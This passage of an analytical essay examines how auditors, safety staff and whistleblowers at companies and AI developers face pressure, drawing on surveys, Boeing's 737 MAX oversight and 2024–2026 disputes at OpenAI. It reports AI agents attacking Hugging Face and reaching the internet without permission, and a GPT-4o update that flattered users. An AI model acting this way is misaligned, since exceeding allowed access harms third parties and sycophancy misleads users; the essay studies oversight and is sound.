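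Both surveys asked whether something had ever happened, which says little about how often it happens. If a head of audit has a 4% chance each year of receiving an improper instruction, the chance of at least one in a 20-year career is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

So such instructions could be rare in any given year, even with the 55% figure. The surveys also don't show how many auditors gave in or whether the disputed findings were correct. They are more than a decade old, and none of the auditors worked on anything like a frontier AI model.

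The worldwide survey is more informative about where the pressure comes from. Its figures on this cover only auditors who reported pressure, and each auditor could name more than one source.

| Source of pressure | Heads of audit | Directors and managers | Staff auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 18% | 11% |
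| Board of directors | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| The internal audit department itself | 9% | 34% | 44% |

Heads of audit most often face pressure from the chief executive, while junior auditors mostly feel it from their own department. Some of this departmental pressure is ordinary supervision. Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced staff may raise trivial issues or write them up badly. But a head of audit can also pass down the chief executive's pressure as editorial advice, without the junior auditor knowing where it came from.

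The usual motive was to avoid making managers look bad, not to hide a crime. When a smaller group described what had happened, at least 70% chose the answer that the finding would reflect badly on key operational managers. The penalties for resisting were mostly small too, with 33% mentioning exclusion from meetings, 18% lost opportunities, and only 1% a pay cut. But excluding auditors from meetings is quite an effective way to stop the next finding, because they need to hear about problems early.

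### Whether a line to the board helps

The standard protection for a chief auditor is a reporting line to the board, but most chief auditors have two lines. The functional line covers the audit plan, the budget and the auditor's appointment, while the administrative line covers everyday matters. Rittenberg found that 72% of chief auditors reported functionally to the board or its audit committee, but only 26% reported to it administratively. In North America, 80% reported functionally to the board, yet management evaluated the performance of 61%. An audit executive in Zimbabwe told Rittenberg that the audit committee usually accepts management's evaluation.

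Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and a decline in perceived risk. These are associations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. The studies also concern having internal audit, rather than who it reports to.

Evidence about the reporting line itself is less encouraging. In an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, found that auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high fraud risk to the board's audit committee than to management, so they gave the committee lower estimates of the risk. This is probably because taking a problem to the board, rather than privately to a manager, amounts to accusing people the auditor still has to work with.

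The regional figures in the worldwide survey don't show a benefit from reporting to the board either. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest share of audit heads with a functional reporting line to the board (87%) and also the largest share of auditors who reported pressure (31%). East Asia and the Pacific had the lowest figures for both (62% and 15%), although 19% of auditors there declined to answer. In the other five regions, the share with a line to the board ranged from 63% to 80%, but the share reporting pressure varied only from 25% to 27%. The comparison is crude because regions differ in many ways and auditors may have faced the pressure at an earlier employer with a different structure. A direct line could also help auditors resist pressure without making it less common.

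Miller and Rittenberg's interviews suggest that a reporting line to the audit committee can work when the chief auditor has a strong relationship with the committee's head, which was a key protection against management. This protection failed when the committee didn't want to hear bad news, or when its chair or the chief executive controlled it even though it was formally independent.

Auditors in departments of one to three people reported more pressure (27%) than those in most larger departments, though refusals to answer rose with department size. An AI developer setting up internal audit for the first time would probably start with a department of about that size and a chief executive who had never worked with internal auditors.

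### Boeing's delegated unit

A unit at Boeing has a much stronger formal claim to independence than most auditors do, because its members act for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve every new aircraft design. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so it delegates some checks to manufacturers' employees. According to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, an employee doing this work is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. The employee also works as an ordinary Boeing engineer, and Boeing sets the pay for both roles.

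The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 members of the unit.

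Boeing surveyed the unit that November, at the height of the certification work. Of the more than 520 members who took part, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. When this figure came up at a congressional hearing in 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, which doesn't measure how many had experienced it.

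Members who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. If the unit already had 1,500 members in 2016 and none of the others had felt any pressure, the share would fall to about

(0.39 × 520) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 14%.

Even that would be about 200 people. The survey doesn't show that any of them approved an unsafe design because of it. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which unit members failed to pass important safety information to the FAA, which they represented, because no rule required them to. Some had tried to raise the same issues inside Boeing, their employer.

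In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020). Boeing then moved management of the unit away from the design engineers and business divisions. Congress asked for an independent review, and a panel of experts spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysing seven surveys and holding over 250 interviews. It reported in February 2024. The table compares Boeing's measures with the problems the panel still found.

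| Source of influence | What Boeing had done | What the panel still found |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Separated the unit's management from design engineering in 2021 | Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones |
| Pay and job security | Gave the unit its own management | Salary decisions and rankings for temporary layoffs left room for retaliation |
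| Performance review | Audited each engineer's delegated work every year | The company supervisor who controlled the engineer's pay and career took part |
| Work assignments | Trained staff not to interfere with the unit | Some members reported unrequested changes of assignment, or a change in how their leaders behaved |
| Complaints | Set up a confidential reporting portal in 2019 and an ombudsperson in 2022 | Managers might investigate reports from their own part of the company, and staff doubted that the portal was anonymous |

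The FAA's panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation. The panel's evidence consists largely of examples, so it doesn't show how often retaliation happened. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. When the panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its changes to the unit were working, Boeing provided none.

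Executive pay may help explain why the old habits lasted. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022, so a supervisor's bosses had much stronger financial reasons to care about other things.

A unit that reports to the regulator is still vulnerable to decisions by the regulator's managers. FAA staff told the panel of cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An engineer in the unit could therefore resist all pressure inside Boeing and still be overruled by an agreement between Boeing and FAA managers.

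At a Senate hearing in April 2024, committee chair Maria Cantwell said that interference was still occurring (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations that September, in an update to its page on the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

### A line that bypasses the site manager

In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studied the Moura mine disaster, argues that a company's structure creates its culture, so he thinks companies often make a mistake by trying to change attitudes first. If a refinery's safety engineers report to the refinery manager, who has production targets and a tight budget, they need that manager's goodwill every time they object to something. Hopkins would have them report to a safety executive at headquarters, who reports to the chief executive. The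 engineers would still work at the refinery, but its manager would no longer control their careers, and someone more senior would have to hear about any disagreement between them.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP created a central safety and operational risk function and placed the function's own staff inside the operating divisions.

Boeing's experience supports Hopkins's view that control over pay and careers matters, but it also shows that a new organisation chart achieves little if people still answer to their old bosses. Independence can also make cooperation harder. The FAA's panel heard that unit members and other engineers had become hesitant to work together on compliance questions, partly because others could see a heated discussion as interference. A safety engineer whom colleagues treat as an inspector may hear about problems later than one they treat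 as a teammate.

At an AI developer, the equivalent would be for the tester to report to a head of safety rather than to the leader of the team that built the model. This should help when the pressure comes from the team leader, but much less when the chief executive wants the release, because Hopkins's reporting line ends with the chief executive. A refinery manager and the chief executive of an oil company have somewhat different interests, since one refinery's production is a small part of the company's business but an explosion there could ruin the whole company. An AI developer may have only one or two leading models, and their release dates are the chief executive's own deadlines.

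### When the chief executive helps to oversee the company

The reporting line therefore has to continue to the board, but the chief executive may sit on the board too. Altman was a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee for its first few months, until September 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board that receives the Risk Reports, although outside trustees help to choose the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of the board, and he controls a majority of the shareholder votes, which is enough to choose the directors.

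It is normal for a chief executive to sit on the board, and useful because the other directors can get informed answers to their questions. It becomes a problem when the question is whether the chief executive is wrong. Suppose that a chief auditor at an AI developer finds that the company released a model on the strength of a weak test, and that the chief executive approved the release. The experiment on fraud risk suggests that an auditor who has to present this finding with the chief executive in the room may well soften it beforehand.

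Some of the protection is easy to arrange. The auditing profession's standards already require the other directors to meet the auditor alone. Those directors can also evaluate the auditor and set the auditor's pay and budget without asking management for a recommendation. They can do much the same for the head of safety, although that person usually has to report to management as well. The chief executive can stay out of any discussion of a release that he or she approved. The surveys suggest that at many ordinary companies, the directors still don't evaluate the auditor.

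Directors are harder to protect. Anyone thinking of taking a serious finding to a board would remember what happened to the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. If the chief executive can replace the directors, or can count on staff and investors to force them out, every internal reporting line eventually leads back to the chief executive, and a chief auditor who disagrees with the chief executive has no one else inside the company to report to.

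## Whether staff speak up and what happens when they do

Before a disagreement can reach the chief executive, someone has to tell a boss about the problem. The tester who found the dangerous laboratory procedure could say nothing, finish the planned tests and let the release go ahead. Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that many people in this position stay silent, often for reasons other than fear of losing their jobs.

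### Why employees keep bad news to themselves

In the influential paper *Organizational Silence* (2000), management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that a whole workforce can come to believe that raising problems is pointless and dangerous. Managers encourage this belief without meaning to. Many dislike criticism, assume that employees mostly look after themselves, and treat disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with the team. So they make decisions at the top, rarely ask for views, and brush off bad news. Employees also talk to each other, so someone who has never had a bad experience can learn to keep quiet from a colleague who has.

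That paper was theoretical. In 2003 Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is too small to establish a rate, and a single occasion was enough to be counted. Employees mentioned the fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker more often than the fear of punishment. A rule against retaliation does little for a tester who mainly fears being seen as someone who always delays releases. It does nothing for one who thinks management will ignore the report, because only a record of acting on reports can change that belief.

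Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. The idea grew out of *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. A second researcher, who didn't know the rates, then observed the units and found that staff in the high-rate units talked about mistakes much more openly. The better-led teams probably had higher recorded rates because they hid fewer errors, not because they made more.

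Eight units are a small sample, and nobody had a complete count of actual errors. But recorded errors, like recorded injuries, depend partly on how much people report. If one team makes 20 errors and reports 80%, it records 16. A team that makes 40 and reports 20% records eight, so it looks safer despite making twice as many errors. Edmondson's larger 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer linked psychological safety to asking for help, discussing errors and seeking feedback. An AI developer whose safety staff report few concerns therefore has little reason to feel reassured.

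### Hotlines and safety committees

Companies that receive more internal reports seem to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less in fines and settlements. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through one provider's systems. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

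Good management might explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits, so a company can't assume that a new hotline will bring the same benefits. Many hotline reports also concern harassment or pay, which an employee can recognise without technical knowledge. Lawsuits may fall because the company fixed its problems early, or because it dealt with them quietly so that the people affected never found out. Heavy use of a hotline is better evidence that management learns of hazards than that outsiders do.

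Some countries go further and give workers their own safety officials. In Britain, regulations from 1977 let recognised trade unions appoint safety representatives, who can inspect the workplace, investigate hazards and require the employer to set up a joint committee. The law forbids employers to punish them for doing this. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) found that British manufacturing workplaces where unions chose all the worker members of a joint committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management made the safety arrangements alone.

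Better reporting can hide such a benefit, as it did in the hospitals. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared union and non-union coal mines in the United States, where unions have long pressed for safety. Union mines had 13% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 28% to 83% fewer deaths, both of which are hard to conceal. They also recorded more minor injuries, probably because union miners reported them more often. Neither study separates the effect of safety representatives from a union's other work, such as bargaining over hours or protecting members from dismissal. Still, that protection may be a large part of why representatives are useful.

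Members of safety units at AI developers don't have this protection, and management rather than the workforce chooses them.

### Reporting channels at AI developers

OpenAI has an anonymous "integrity hotline", which it mentioned when staff publicly criticised the company in 2024 (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*). At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has violated its safety policy. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy, which it did under public pressure. None of the major developers published figures on how many reports staff made or what came of them. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, but outsiders still can't tell whether staff use it.

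In 2025, campaigners interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers, many of whom said they didn't know about, understand or trust the internal channels. One was uneasy about even asking what the procedure was. Another expected an official report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, much like the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed. The employees had agreed to talk to people who support whistleblowers, so they were probably more worried or dissatisfied than their colleagues, and their answers can't show what share of staff feel the same way. A developer could find out with an anonymous survey and publish the result.

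Internal channels matter because most people try them first. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had first tried to raise their concern inside the company.

Staff sometimes raise concerns without effect. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that relays this account from The New York Times. If it is accurate, management knew about the monitoring gap well before the incident, even if nobody in charge understood in June what the agents were doing.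 The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

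That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and about half withheld their names. They asked developers to support open criticism and to create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers gave few details of the risks. That made their claims hard to assess, although the signers were objecting to confidentiality agreements that limited what they could say.

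Anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the SEC, and senators led by Brian Schatz asked Sam Altman whether the company's agreements kept staff from talking to regulators, as *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports.

The dispute led OpenAI to drop its threat to take back shares and publish its policy on raising concerns, and California passed a law protecting some AI whistleblowers. But the signers didn't get the protection they wanted for going public, and shares can still keep people quiet without any agreement, because an employee whose wealth depends on the company's valuation has a reason not to damage it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing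 up Anthropic's valuation". He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, and that his worry was about what competition would do later.

### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later, the three gave their own accounts. The table draws on NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by critics of OpenAI who support whistleblowers.

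| | Work at OpenAI | Reason each says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | The way Korbak communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job"; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication of a leak | Never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
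| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | Had access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it; opened an email by accident and reported this within minutes |

On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and to protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They denied leaking the concerns, reported in the press in September, about how hard OpenAI's latest model, Astra, was to monitor. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. In November, OpenAI went ahead and brought in its four outside assessors.

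OpenAI rejected their account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

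Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research and had helped write the outside report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected that model designs had leaked to an outside expert. Bloomberg had reported earlier that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

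OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, who it believes received it or which rules it believes they broke. On 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI for these details by 13 November, and asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

The public facts fit more than one explanation. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what an employee shared, which is a serious problem if the employee handles model designs. But many people use them out of habit, and OpenAI had allowed Greenblatt to examine internal records. The three also report different reasons, which is consistent with separate violations but also with managers looking for grounds to dismiss three outspoken people. Both explanations could be partly true, since someone can break a real rule that the company would have overlooked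 in a more agreeable employee.

The best evidence would therefore be how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by engineers and salespeople. Its account becomes much more believable if it has dismissed them, and the researchers' account does if it usually gives them a warning. OpenAI has this information and could show it to its board or an independent lawyer without publishing anything confidential.

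### Why a dismissal can silence people who did nothing wrong

Colleagues have to decide what to do before they know the real reason for a dismissal, and they may never learn it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tester would lose $2 million in shares if the company fired them, and believes that reporting an unwelcome finding carries a 1% chance of this. The expected cost of speaking up is

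0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000.

If three colleagues in safety suddenly lose their jobs and the tester now puts the chance at 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000. This estimate may be completely wrong, since the company may have fired the three for good reasons and may never have punished anyone for a safety report. But the tester will still decide based on it, and the personal benefit of reporting is still close to zero.

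A vague explanation makes this worse. Colleagues who hear "You shared the design of this model with a person outside the company" know what to avoid and can otherwise carry on safely, but those who hear "Mishandled sensitive information" have to guess, and the cautious response is to avoid outside researchers altogether. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". That warning may itself frighten people, whether or not it is justified. A chilling effect is plausible, but nobody has published figures on whether OpenAI's staff raised fewer concerns afterwards.

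Earlier departures will have influenced how staff interpreted this one. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, later said he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation during the dispute over Altman, and had written a critical memo. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautions that this is only one side of the story. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with it and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation, as Sayidali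 and colleagues note, and a company would find it just as hard to prove that it wasn't.

Companies still have good reason not to tolerate leaks from their safety staff. These staff often have unusually wide access, and a thief or a rival could use a model's design or a description of its defences. The tester's notes on split-up questions would be dangerous in the wrong hands until someone fixed the model. OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry, since the dismissals came after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If developers can't trust their staff to follow rules about outside contacts, they will probably let fewer outsiders in.

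The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A promise that broad would be hard to keep, because a document about a model's architecture can be both a safety warning and a trade secret. A company could instead write down in advance which outside researchers its safety staff may talk to, what they may share and which messaging apps they may use. It could also give written reasons for any dismissal and have the board's safety committee review dismissals of safety staff before they take effect. Reviewing every case would slow the response to a real leak, though the company could suspend the person's access during the review.

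### Whom the law protects

American law gives private employees little protection for warning about a danger that isn't illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main exception for AI. The table compares it with other protections that could apply to an AI developer's staff.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
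| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Government, law enforcement, or people inside the company with power to investigate |
| Federal securities law | People who report to the SEC, and staff of listed companies who report internally | Securities violations, such as misleading investors | The SEC or, at listed companies, a superior |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

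Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule removes part of the difficulty of proving retaliation.

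SB 53's protections have considerable limits. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The tester would probably qualify if the laboratory procedure produced something that could spread through a city, but not if it produced a poison that could kill a family. A software engineer who stumbled on the same flaw would have no protection under SB 53, since looking for such risks isn't the engineer's job. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

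SB 53 would also have been little help to Korbak, Balesni and Wang, even if everything they say is true. They may well have been among the people it protects, but it does not cover disclosures to METR or Redwood Research. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, making the same point about California law in general. Bullock doubted that the law should protect disclosures to private safety groups, and withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. One sensible reason for the restriction is that public officials have duties of confidentiality that private researchers may not have. But METR's staff could probably judge a technical warning about a model much faster than an attorney general's office could.

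No single federal law covers private-sector employees who warn about AI. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only for government employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report such dangers, even if nobody had broken a law and the danger fell below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues described them. Using the Hugging Face incident as a test case, they found it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the agents' escape and told a government body about it.

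The EU's directive comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" signers asked for. It protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Companies with at least 50 workers must also run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and because each EU country puts the directive into effect through its own legislation, a tester in San Francisco may find it hard to rely on.

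## What management does with an unwelcome finding

Legal protection might help the tester report the dangerous laboratory procedure, but someone else decides what to do about it. Outsiders can follow five such decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, some in much more detail than others.

| Case | What the company found | Who heard | What management decided | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
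| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought the model felt off | The people deciding on the launch | To release it | Users complained, and OpenAI then explained |
| A violent ChatGPT user, June 2025 | The user had described gun violence | About a dozen staff and, by most accounts, company leaders | To ban the account but not call the police | The press reported it after a mass shooting |
| Training pause, summer 2026 | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Company leaders | To pause some training for two weeks and some for longer | OpenAI announced it |
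| Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out the "Critical" level | Company leaders and the White House | To pause some work and strengthen safeguards before release | OpenAI announced it the next day |
| Mythos, June 2026 | The model was Anthropic's most capable at hacking | Not public | To release a safer version | Anthropic described its caution at launch |

These cases are a biased sample. The first two became public because something went wrong, and the companies had some reason to publicise the other three, which made them look responsible. The table doesn't include hazards that managers quietly fixed or concealed.

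### The update that felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Before each launch, experienced staff try out the model in what they call a "vibe check", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. But the company's measurements and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. Users complained that it flattered them absurdly, and within three days the company began withdrawing it. A week after the launch, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that releasing it was "the wrong call".

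It is less clear how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and that some were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem there but left it out of the formal test results. In that case, the people deciding on the launch may have read only that the model felt off, a vague concern that is easy to overrule.

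The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. According to four employees, people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, a rate that had become an important measure of success for the product team. But people like flattery, so the model's flattery had probably raised the same rate that OpenAI was weighing against its testers' doubts.

The OpenAI tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

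That promise will be hard to keep when it means losing users. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to its March version. Sam Altman considered that version too sycophantic as well, but the company didn't want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model OpenAI had introduced wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

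### The user OpenAI did not report to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automatic abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in a shooting that ended at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

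Accounts differ on who decided not to call the police:

- Fortune (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the decision to the group of employees who had debated it.
- The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the same report, attributes it to management.
- Lawsuits described by Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

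If the reviewers made the decision themselves, they misjudged a hard case. If executives overruled them, the finding reached the company's final decision-makers, but they did not act on it. The lawsuits' version is the most serious because it would mean that people responsible for the company's image had the final say on a question of public safety. The courts may eventually establish which account is right.

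The reviewers followed a rule that reserved police referrals for imminent threats, and OpenAI had concluded that this user didn't meet that threshold. After the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had made its criteria more flexible, since a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, method and time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. Altman apologised to the town in April.

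A looser rule has a drawback too, because it would lead to more false reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 users a year describe violence and five of them go on to attack someone. Reporting everyone would send the police after 9,995 people who were not going to attack anyone. If reviewers could pick out the 100 most worrying users and include four of the five attackers, 96 reports would be false, or 24 for each attacker identified. Reviewers who can narrow the list this much are very valuable, but only if the company acts on their recommendations.

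Banning the account ended the company's known connection with the user but did not reduce the danger to other people. It also didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI disclosed in the same letter. The company didn't notice that account until the police released the suspect's name.

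### The training pause

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 disrupted its work much more than banning an account would have. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. Meanwhile, OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work.

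OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. The dates suggest that the incident mattered more. OpenAI's announcement on 18 August described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. The tests of Astra were probably already under way and may have contributed, but they can't have been the whole reason. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also quotes a source who traced a wider change in thinking at AI developers to the Hugging Face incident.

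Some OpenAI staff had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, but nobody is known to have paused training because of it. Leaders paused the company's largest training run after another company became a victim of the same behaviour. They may never have heard about the staff's earlier observation.

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's rating of its Astra model is the best example of an internal finding that changed what a company did. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*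 (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

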